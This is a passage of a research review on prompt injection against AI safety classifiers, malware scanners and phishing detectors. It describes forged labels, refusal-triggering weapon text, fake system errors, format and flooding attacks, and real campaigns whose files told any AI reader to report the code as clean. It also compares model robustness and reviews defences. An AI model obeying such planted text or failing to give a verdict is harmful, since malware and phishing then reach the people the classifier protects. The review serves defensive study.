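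A model can also hold information about a text's role without acting on it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. Probes could tell the two cases apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks were misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B, altering this role signal in layers 8–16 never changed which tool the model chose, but altering it in layers 18–22 changed the choice in 82–98% of cases.

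### What the tests inside the guard could not settle

Kanwat tried a similar experiment on Shieldstral, with 100 pairs of inputs. In each pair, the harmful request and the harmless decoy swapped places. Copying part of the model's internal state from one input to the other can show which part determines the verdict.

Copying the state at the final token in the later layers changed at least 99% of verdicts, which is unsurprising because the guard produces its answer at that token. Copying the states at the forged labels, with or without the question between them, changed no more than 3%. The labels may still matter, because their text was the same in both inputs and there was little difference to transfer.

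Kanwat therefore treats the experiment as uninformative. It doesn't show how the labels redirect the guard, or why the original request still influences some verdicts. It also left out the states at the request and the decoy. Including them would have tested more directly which passage the verdict depends on.

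## Text that makes the classifier refuse or return an unusable answer

Injected text can also get harmful content past a filter by preventing the classifier from giving a verdict. The attacker includes something that the model's makers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help building a weapon. The model then refuses to answer, and the surrounding software records no detection.

A classifier that refuses to answer gives no warning about harmful content, so a refusal isn't the safe outcome it is in a chat, where it means the user gets nothing harmful. Injected text can cause this refusal without making the model treat a false claim as true or follow an order.

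### How a refusal becomes a miss

Some refusals come from the model itself, and others come from a *guardrail*, a separate filter that checks the model's input and output. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a guardrail cuts off the answer and replaces it with a refusal instead of having the model reconsider, even if the model was already describing the malware correctly.

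Forbidden text at the top of a file may stop a scanner that reads the file in order before it reaches any code. The position of the text makes little difference to a guardrail that checks the whole file at once.

When the classifier refuses or returns an unusable answer, the result depends on the developer's software. Suppose a company has a model check ten files before its programmers can install them. Five are malicious, and the model would normally flag them all, but two contain a comment their author added to ask for weapon-building instructions. The other five are harmless, though one is a test file for a chatbot's safety filter and so contains sample harmful requests.

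The scanner sends each file to the model with a prompt for a one-word answer, "malicious" or "safe". The model returns "malicious" three times, "safe" four times, and an apology for the two altered files and the test file.

One version of the software blocks a file if the answer is "malicious" and installs everything else. Another version installs a file only if the answer is "safe", blocks it if the answer is "malicious", and otherwise holds it for a further check.

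| | Software that passes unanswered files | Software that holds unanswered files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files blocked | 3 | 3 |
| Malicious files held | 0 | 2 |
| Malicious files installed | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless files installed | 5 | 4 |
| Harmless files held | 0 | 1 |
| Share of malicious files installed | 40% | 0% |
| Share of harmless files held | 0% | 20% |

The model gave the same ten answers both times. A developer who never thought about refusals could easily write the first version, since it works as long as the model always answers. The second version depends on the further check. If a busy reviewer releases held files without reading them, the two malicious files still get through.

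### The Hades campaign

In June 2026, attackers hid a self-spreading program in packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public libraries. The program stole passwords and access keys. StepSecurity (2026), a company that monitors such attacks, named the operation the Hades campaign and listed 29 affected packages on PyPI, the main library for Python, many of them tools for biology research. SecurityWeek reported 471 malicious artifacts across PyPI and npm, a similar library for JavaScript.

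Importing an infected package ran a JavaScript file that began with an override command in plain English. According to StepSecurity, the command instructed any model reading the file to ignore the code below it, classify the package as clean and write a safe report. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes text about nuclear and biological weapons, and quotes an analysis that found both fake system instructions and content likely to trigger a refusal.

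These accounts are compatible, because the same block of text can lead a model either to obey the command and return "safe" or to refuse and return nothing useful. Both results help the attacker if the software lets through files that get no usable answer.

The reports leave little doubt that the text was meant to disrupt AI scanners, since it addresses an AI model and has no effect on the program. They are much weaker evidence that it worked. StepSecurity warns that scanners "can be coerced" into missing the malware, and the analysis that Schneier quotes limits the danger to "weak pipelines", but neither names a scanner that failed.

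Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested named models on a file from an npm package infected by Shai-Hulud, the family of worms that includes Hades. The file opened with text about classified weapons documents and, unlike the Hades text that StepSecurity described, contained no request for a "safe" verdict.

Claude returned no analysis in any of the ways Cohen used it, including through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gemini returned none through its API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

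In the blocked cases, the model had sometimes begun to list the right warning signs before the guardrail erased them, so a model's skill at finding malware does not prevent this failure. The two Gemini results also show that testing a model in a chatbot can fail to predict how it will behave inside a scanner.

The test used a single file, and Cohen doesn't report a run with the opening text removed. Guardrails can also react to malware, so the malicious code itself might have caused some of the refusals. If it did, those models would be unreliable scanners even for files whose authors hadn't tried to interfere with scanning.

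Of the reports on these campaigns, Cohen's comes closest to showing a named product fail. Claude and Gemini's API failed to give a verdict, but Cohen doesn't identify a commercial scanner that then treated the missing verdict as a pass.

### GuardBreaker and fake system errors

In *GuardBreaker* (2026), the security company ESET describes a simpler case, which it made public in August. UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used a malicious script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script contained a request for help making a nuclear weapon.

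UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy companies. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), it has also passed targets on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The trick has therefore spread beyond mass attacks on programmers to a group that selects its victims. Like the copying of FRUITSHELL's comment, this spread is weak evidence that the trick works.

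ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The inference is more convincing because the comment has no other apparent purpose. The group's other recent attacks also support it, because their malware checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, two tools that analysts use to study suspicious programs.

There is no public evidence that the GuardBreaker technique worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reporting identifies no AI model or security product that it bypassed.

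Attackers can also try to prevent a verdict without mentioning a forbidden subject. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac program that contains 38 fabricated system messages. The messages report failures that never happened, to make a model analysing the file stop as if its own session had broken down. SentinelOne attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Training a model to refuse less often wouldn't help against this attack.

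ESET mentions another attacker, whose npm package repeated the same short phrase tens of thousands of times in its main file before the malicious script, apparently to exceed the model's input limit. If the scanner cut the file to fit, the model could return a well-formed "safe" verdict without receiving the malicious part. Software that holds files only when the verdict is missing would let this one through.

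### Answers that the software cannot read

A model can also reach the right conclusion but return it in a form the software can't use. Cloudflare saw what it calls "format breakdown" when it added 1,000 reassuring comments to malicious scripts. Two of the three flagship models it tested sometimes returned garbled text or refusals instead of the required answer.

Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened, and the rate could change the conclusion. One of the two was the flagship model, whose detection rate rose from 67% to 76%. If the 76% excluded malformed answers and, hypothetically, a fifth of all answers were malformed, the model would have flagged only 61% of the scripts. The comments would then have helped the attacker if the software let through scripts that didn't get a usable answer.

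Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, studied the problem in phishing websites. They asked models to return a small structured record with a field that says whether a site is phishing, and added hidden text to imitation login pages. Three of their five main techniques can cause a missing verdict:

- Refusal triggers include violent, explicit or illegal requests.
- Format attacks ask for a different file format, different field names or another type of value.
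- Flooding asks for endless or repetitive output, so that the model reaches its length limit before it finishes.

In one example of a format attack, the hidden text asks the model to answer as a police dog and to put a bark in the field that should contain "true" or "false". A person would still understand the verdict, but a program that checks for "true" would not find it.

Koide and colleagues also list the familiar order to ignore all previous instructions among the refusal triggers. Many newer models resist that order, as the tests of override commands showed. But even when a model would resist it, a cloud provider's content filter may flag the phrase as an attack and return an error, which leaves the phishing site without a verdict.

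The study counts an attack as successful whenever the field is empty or contains anything other than "true". All the models had correctly flagged the same pages in repeated tests without injected text, so the added text probably caused most of the failures. However, the overall success rates combine wrong verdicts with missing ones. Software that held pages with missing verdicts would stop those attacks, so an attacker's real success rate against it would be lower.

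In several cases, the structured answer was broken but the model's written explanation still mentioned signs of phishing. False claims that a page was for teaching or research were the most effective technique overall. Koide and colleagues didn't include refusal triggers or format attacks when they repeated the experiment on real phishing sites. They also searched live phishing sites for such attacks and found no clear examples. So far, real attempts to prevent a verdict have come mainly from malware.

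### Guard models that answer the prompt

Guard models are trained to answer in a fixed format, which should make them less prone to this, but they don't always follow it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Two of the guards sometimes replied to a prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

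Young calls this "helpful mode" and suggests that the guards reverted to behavior from their earlier training as general assistants. The study didn't test that explanation. A program identified these replies by their length and conversational style, and people checked only a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

Young considers the failure worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself writes harmful material, such as disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. That seems overstated for most uses, because a guard's output normally goes to other software and the attacker never sees it. The study also limited each answer to 128 tokens, about 100 words, so the guards can't have written much. The more common danger is that the software finds no verdict in the reply and lets the prompt through.

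Young's other figures suggest how large that danger could be. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly cleared 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% must have received no usable verdict, whether because the guard answered the prompt or for some other reason. The same subtraction works for harmless prompts:

| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
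|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Cleared | 12.5% | 65.7% |
| No usable verdict | 37.6% | 8.6% |

This guard's miss rate would be 50.1% if the software passed every unanswered prompt and 12.5% if it held them all.

These failures happened without text written specifically to prevent a verdict, although many of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks. The prompt format also contributed to some guards' failures. When Young tried seven styles of instructions on Nemotron-Safety-8B, between 13% and 21% of its outputs could not be read as verdicts. Some missing verdicts are therefore due to ordinary unreliability, which an attacker can exploit without understanding its cause.

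### Can a refusal serve as an alarm?

Security analysts argue that conventional scanners don't interpret English, so a request for weapon instructions has no effect on them. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, the Hades text is "not a magical bypass", because searches for known patterns, checks for scrambled code and monitoring of a program's behaviour all still work. Cohen lists three warning signs in the Shai-Hulud package that are detectable without a model. One is that the package ran a program as soon as someone installed it, although it supposedly contained only descriptions of data types.

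Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that some of these older methods may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

Injected text doesn't weaken a conventional scanner, but the scanner may still miss a new piece of malware. Paganini (2026) reports in *macOS.Gaslight* that conventional engines didn't detect the Mac program with the fake system messages when researchers first described it. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors detected a sample. A few days or weeks without detection can be enough for an attacker. Companies also added language models to their scanners partly because fixed rules struggle with disguised code, so neither method fully replaces the other.

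Another option is to treat a refusal as a warning. BugsToday recommends that a refusal trigger escalation instead of approval. Cohen treats a refusal as an empty result and would send the file to a conventional scanner, an isolated test computer or a person. Cohen also regards text written to manipulate an analyser as evidence against the file, whatever the model's verdict.

With Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, missing verdicts were about 4.4 times as common for harmful prompts as for harmless ones (37.6% against 8.6%). A missing verdict is therefore a useful sign that a prompt is harmful, but a weak one when nearly all prompts are harmless. If a service received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the guard behaved as it did in Young's test, holding the prompts without a verdict would stop about 38 harmful ones that would otherwise get through. It would also hold about 851 harmless ones, or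 23 for each harmful one.

Few companies would pay people to read all of those. But the calculation is based on an unreliable guard and chat prompts, and a good model that scans software might refuse far less often. None of the reports on Hades or GuardBreaker measures how often models refuse harmless packages. Biology software could be a difficult case, because its documentation may legitimately discuss dangerous microbes, and the Hades attackers chose many packages from that field.

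The harm from a delay also depends on what the company is holding back. A programmer can usually keep using the old version of a package for a day while someone checks the new one, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's reply will probably leave. For software packages, where one miss can expose a whole company's passwords, holding unanswered files seems clearly worth the delay. An automatic second check could clear many of these files without a person, since several models in Cohen's test read the file that others refused.

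An alarm triggered by the injected text itself should raise fewer false alarms than one triggered by every refusal, because there is almost no reason for an installation script to contain a request for nuclear weapon instructions. The main exceptions would be files like the chatbot test in the example above. But such an alarm would not catch every attempt, since the fake system errors show that attackers can use other wording.

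Fetterman and Cohen both recommend telling the model to treat the file only as evidence. This could reduce the model's own refusals, but it may not affect a separate guardrail, which can react to the forbidden text regardless of the developer's instructions.

Attackers could also exploit the practice of holding files for review by submitting many harmless files that make the classifier refuse, until reviewers fall behind or start approving files without reading them. ESET similarly raises the possibility that attackers could cause delays by pushing AI agents towards actions that need human review.

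## How deployed models compare

In any single test, some models resist injected text much better than others, but no model has consistently done best across tests. The ranking changes with the content under review, the kind of injected text and the part of a web page that contains it. A ranking based on malware or chat messages is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for an email filter.

### Four models on the same phishing pages

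Koide and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on the same phishing pages: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They built imitation login pages for ten brands, wrote 25 injected messages and put each message in eight places on every page, producing 2,000 altered pages. The models received each page's code, a screenshot and the web address.

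The pages should have been easy to classify, because the brands were famous and the addresses were random strings of letters. All four models flagged every unaltered page in five rounds of tests.

The messages use five techniques. Five messages give false reassurance, claiming the page is for research, training or a demonstration. Eight are meant to change the model's role, mostly by asking it to answer as someone easily fooled or as a weak or faulty AI. The other twelve use the refusal triggers (4), format attacks (5) and flooding (3) described above.

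An attacker can hide these messages in six places: the page's title and description, scripts and comments in its code, elements the browser doesn't display, visible text too small or faint to notice, images, and the web address. The 2,000 pages covered the first five. Koide and colleagues tested the address separately, on 200 pages whose code they left unchanged.

The table shows the share of pages that each model failed to flag. The short prompt contained only the question of whether the page was phishing, while the detailed one included instructions for checking the page's address, appearance and code.

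| Test | Pages | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the page, short prompt | 2,000 | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Text in the page, detailed prompt | 2,000 | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Text in the address, short prompt | 200 | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Text in the address, detailed prompt | 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Real phishing sites, short prompt | 225 | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
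| Real phishing sites, detailed prompt | 225 | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 was the most resistant to text in the page, but Gemma 3 was the most resistant to text in the address. Gemma may be more likely to flag any unfamiliar address. With the short prompt, it wrongly flagged 6.5% of 250 harmless, little-known websites, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 Fast wrongly flagged 5.2% and was the least resistant to text in the address.

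The detailed prompt made GPT-5 much more resistant to text in the page, but it made Grok 4 Fast less resistant. A developer who compared the two models with only one prompt would badly misjudge how much their resistance differs.

With the short prompt, the most effective technique was false reassurance, which worked on 58.3% of pages for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Grok 4 Fast. The other four techniques averaged about 35% for GPT-5 and 57% for Grok, calculated by subtracting the false reassurance pages from the totals. GPT-5's advantage therefore doesn't depend on false reassurance alone. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of brand, since success rates usually differed by only 11–17 percentage points between the brands with the highest and lowest rates.

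Injected instructions that appeared only in the page's code generally worked better than those a model had to read from the screen. Koide and colleagues found that faint on-screen text worked mainly on models that were good at reading images. A more capable model could therefore be easier to fool with such text, because it can read words that a weaker model misses.

### Parts of existing detectors, and real sites

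Some published phishing detectors, such as PhishLLM and KnowPhish, use one step to decide whether a page asks for a password or similar details and another to identify the brand the page imitates. Koide and colleagues tested both steps on screenshots of 40 pages containing faint injected text.

| Step | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the page ask for login details? | 8 of 40 wrong | 3 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
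| Which brand does it imitate? | 5 of 40 wrong | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

GPT-5 did worse than Gemma 3 on both steps, although it had done much better on the full pages. In some successful attacks, models named an invented organisation from the injected text as the page's brand. GPT-5 may have read the faint text more often than Gemma did, but the study didn't test this. With 40 pages, a difference of one or two errors means little, but GPT-5's eight errors against Gemma's one on the login question are harder to attribute to chance.

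An error in one of these steps can cause errors in later ones. If the first step fails to detect that a page asks for a password, the rest of the detector may treat the page as harmless.

To test the models on real sites, Koide and colleagues took 25 phishing pages that the scanning service urlscan.io had labelled malicious. All four models flagged all 25 before the researchers added any text. The researchers then hid three kinds of text (false reassurance, role changes and flooding) in three places on each page, making 225 altered pages. The models ranked in the same order as on the imitation pages with the short prompt, but with the detailed prompt Grok 4 Fast moved from last to second, less than two percentage points ahead of Gemma.

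These results are for each model together with the cloud service that ran it, including the service's default content filter. Koide and colleagues also used a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. All four models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to their successors.

### Why a guard can do well on a leaderboard and badly elsewhere

Developers often choose guard models by their scores on public benchmarks. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

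Young suggests that the guard's developers may have trained it on public prompts or very similar ones. The new prompts may also be harder. Most present a harmful request as business or research, while the public ones often state the harm openly. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations.

The two sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that flagged every prompt would therefore score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones.

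Young reports accuracy for each set but not detection. The overall figures allow an estimate of detection for nine of the guards, within a range that depends on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each guard labeled harmless.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new | Harmless prompts cleared, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
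| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 95.9% |
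| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, as its detection rate fell from about 90% to about a third. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, but it caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Nearly all of its apparent decline comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the second set.

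Young considers Granite Guardian 3.2 5B the best at handling unfamiliar attacks, because its accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on new prompts than on public ones. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and it failed to clear a third of the harmless ones. A small drop can mean that a guard is equally unreliable on both sets.

Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, many policies would allow one of the new prompts, a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guard trained on a different policy could reasonably assign different labels.

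A guard's rank can depend on the wording of its instructions. Across seven styles of prompt, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so it could rank anywhere from fourth to eighth among the ten guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point.

Young didn't test the same prompts with and without injected text, and only 10 of the new prompts were direct override commands, so the study provides little evidence about which guard resists injection best. But injection tests could have the same weakness as these leaderboards if developers have trained models on well-known attack phrases, as may have happened with GPT-4o mini and the plain commands in security logs.

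### A reasoning model as a detector

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, which could help it recognize harmful requests that have been disguised. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with five other filters. The study used 417 harmful requests, disguised with ten jailbreak methods, and 417 harmless requests on the same topics.

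The table shows the share of requests that each filter flagged. The last three columns cover jailbreaks aimed at GPT-4o. TAP has another model rewrite the request repeatedly, CodeChameleon turns it into a programming task, and Crescendo spreads it over a conversation that starts innocently.

| Filter | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | TAP | CodeChameleon | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
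| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 63% | 39% | 95% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 64% | 10% | 76% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 79% | 0% | 97% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 24% | 100% | 46% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard was slightly more accurate than o3 on plain requests (95% versus 93%), but o3 was far better on disguised ones. It flagged at least 94% of the prompts for each of the eight methods used against GPT-4o, while Llama Guard's detection ranged from 38% to 95%. However, o3 flagged only 23% of the prompts that a method called AutoDAN generated against Mistral 7B.

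GradSafe and InjecGuard were weak against different attacks. GradSafe, which analyses how a language model's gradients respond to a prompt, caught 97% of the Crescendo prompts but none of the CodeChameleon ones. InjecGuard, a guard trained to recognise injected prompts, caught 46% of the Crescendo prompts and all of the CodeChameleon ones. PromptGuard's perfect detection rate is not useful because it also flagged every harmless request.

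Xin and colleagues suggest that reasoning may explain o3's advantage. This is plausible, but they didn't test o3 with its reasoning switched off, and part of its advantage may come from flagging more readily. o3 also took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard and cost about one cent per item. Checking 100,000 emails a week would cost about $960.

The attackers in this study were trying to fool the chat model behind the filter. A model that detects a disguised request for malware may still be misled by a note that the security team approved the request.

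### General-purpose models and guards without an attack

Comparing classifiers on text without injected instructions can show what each one gets wrong even when no one is attacking it. Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark, released in July 2026, tested six general-purpose models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven public collections. About half of the items were harmful.

| General-purpose model | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
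|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Before any injection, Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly everything and OLMo 2 7B misses more than half of harmful content, so a low bypass rate in injection tests would mean little for either model.

On the six collections Hu used for this comparison, all four guards had lower false alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%. But Llama 3.1 8B raises that average substantially. Across all seven collections, leaving it out lowers the average from about 33% to 22%. Among the guards, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items. ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

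The study also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output. This version raised false alarms on 16.5% of harmless items, down from 84.8%, but it missed 20.8% of harmful items, up from 7.7%. Overall, reasoning seems to have made the model better at telling harmful content from harmless content.

Small details of the prompt can change whether a general-purpose model tends to flag too much or too little. Hu asked models to choose option A to flag an item or option B to leave it unflagged. Swapping the letters reversed the direction of the errors in 4 of 12 comparisons, all of them with Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B.

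### Results across studies

The table below collects tests that compared detection with and without added text. Some studies kept only items that the model had already flagged, so their detection rate before the attack is 100% by design. For the malware tests, any rating other than "benign" counts as detection. For the forged tasks, the table uses the variant that Kanwat chose in advance, and for the guards' override commands it uses whichever worked best.

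| Model | Content | Added text | Detected before | Detected after | Items | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Phishing pages | Five techniques, in the page | 100% | 60.1% | 2,000 | Koide and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Phishing pages | Five techniques, in the page | 100% | 35.3% | 2,000 | Koide and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Phishing pages | Text in the address | 100% | 80.0% | 200 | Koide and colleagues |
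| Gemma 3 27B | Phishing pages | Text in the address | 100% | 100% | 200 | Koide and colleagues |
| Grok-3 | Reworded phishing emails | Commands and reassurances | 100% | 98.4% | 189 | Hasan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reworded phishing emails | Commands and reassurances | 87.3% | 97.1% | 189 | Hasan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malware | Override command | 100% | 100% | 35 | Choi and colleagues |
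| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malware | False story | 100% | 14% | 35 | Choi and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flawed code | False comments | 91.9% | 91.9% | 100 | Thornton |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Flawed code | False comments | 95.0% | 94.0% | 100 | Thornton |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests | Override command | 100% | 100% | 79–89 | Li, Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Harmful requests | Override command | 100% | 99.3% | 536 | Kanwat |
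| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Harmful requests | Forged task | 100% | 18.3% | 536 | Kanwat |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Harmful requests | Override command | 100% | 79.8% | 168 | Kanwat |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Harmful requests | Forged task | 100% | 26.4% | 168 | Kanwat |
| WildGuard | Chatbot replies | Refusal passage after the reply | 98% | 0% | 50 | Eiras and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Chatbot replies | Refusal passage after the reply | 50% | 72% | 50 | Eiras and colleagues |
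| o3 | Harmful requests | Jailbreak (CodeChameleon) | 99% | 97% | 417 | Xin and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | Harmful requests | Jailbreak (CodeChameleon) | 96% | 39% | 417 | Xin and colleagues |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, caught nearly everything in two tests and almost nothing in the third, for an average of about 69%.

The guards' ranking by resistance changes with the kind of attack. In Kanwat's benchmark, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 1B were the two most resistant to override commands but the two least resistant to the forged task chosen in advance.

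Rankings can also change within one study. Of three models, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the fewest phishing emails when Hasan and colleagues added a plain command, but the most when the emails were reworded and contained one of six added lines.

Newer commercial models seem to resist plain commands well, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also handled the false story about malware better than Gemini did. But in Cohen's test, Claude returned no analysis of a malicious file that a locally run copy of Qwen identified. If a filter lets files through when the model gives no answer, Qwen would have been the safer choice in that test.

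### What developers report about current models

OpenAI and Anthropic describe tests of prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Most of these tests concern agents, which browse websites, write code or operate a computer for a user. An attack succeeds when text in a web page or file gets the agent to do something the attacker wants, so these tests don't measure how often injected text changes a classifier's verdict.

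Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 follows this approach. The relevant section is titled "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems", according to Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

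In a passage about browsing and workplace tasks, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in material that an agent processed succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time. The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

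Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, that chance reached 57.1%. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must resist some attacks much more consistently than others.

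An agent can often defeat an injection by ignoring it and continuing its task, but a classifier still has to judge the text that contains it. Low hijacking rates in agents are therefore encouraging evidence that a model can resist override commands, but weaker evidence that it can resist false claims. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with this. It resisted the direct commands that Li, Huang and colleagues added, but after forged verdicts were added to phishing emails it had flagged, it passed a third of them.

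A test of agents can also reward behaviour that would make a classifier less useful. If an agent notices suspicious text and stops, the test counts the attack as a failure, but a classifier that stopped for the same reason would return no verdict.

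## Defences placed around the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the text it receives, how the prompt presents the content, and what the software does with the answer. Most of these defences are easy to add. Several work well against the kind of injected text they target but often do little against other kinds, and some flag a lot of harmless content.

### Removing comments and hidden text

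The mail software could have deleted the white-on-white paragraph in the fake payroll email before the model read it. Deletion works equally well on commands, false claims and forged tasks, as long as the software can identify which text to delete.

Cloudflare recommends removing all comments from code before analysis. It calls this "highly effective" but reports no test. Removing comments can also destroy useful evidence, since large numbers of reassuring comments made some models more suspicious. Software that removes the comments could preserve that evidence by first counting those addressed to AI.

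Cloudflare also suggests giving variables neutral names, cutting long scripts down to their functional code, and asking about a specific harm such as phishing instead of "abuse". It reports no measured effect for these either.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing every comment, because earlier research found that comments help language models detect flaws. They tested two partial forms of comment removal. In one, the detector first analyses the code without comments, then reads the full code alongside that analysis. It may change its verdict only if it finds a real mistake in the analysis. In the other, a separate model deletes any comment that it can't verify from the visible code.

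Deleting unverifiable comments gave the best protection on all four detectors. The separate analysis also helped substantially, but only where it suited the detector's design. Both methods need at least one more model call. Deletion removes true comments about code elsewhere in the project, which could cause false alarms. The model that sorts the comments also has to read the attacker's text.

Web pages are harder to clean. A program can easily delete comments and elements that the browser doesn't display, but faint text and text inside images would remain. In tests by Koide and colleagues with the short prompt, faint text on the page fooled GPT-5 on 5.2% of pages and Llama 4 Maverick on 63.2%.

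### Label filters and segment scoring

Forged tasks need labels that resemble those in the classifier's prompt, so software can search for such labels. Kanwat first tried two ways of making them harmless. Escaping their brackets, which marks them as ordinary characters, left a bypass rate of 88% on Shieldstral, and removing the labels left 91%. The same words had never bypassed the guard without labels, so the removal probably missed something that the guard still treated as a label.

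Kanwat then tested two stronger defences. A label filter flags any content that contains a chat control marker or a label from a fixed English list, and sends everything else to the guard. Segment scoring cuts the content at the same labels and has the guard score each piece as well as the whole:

final score = max(score of the whole content, highest score of any segment)

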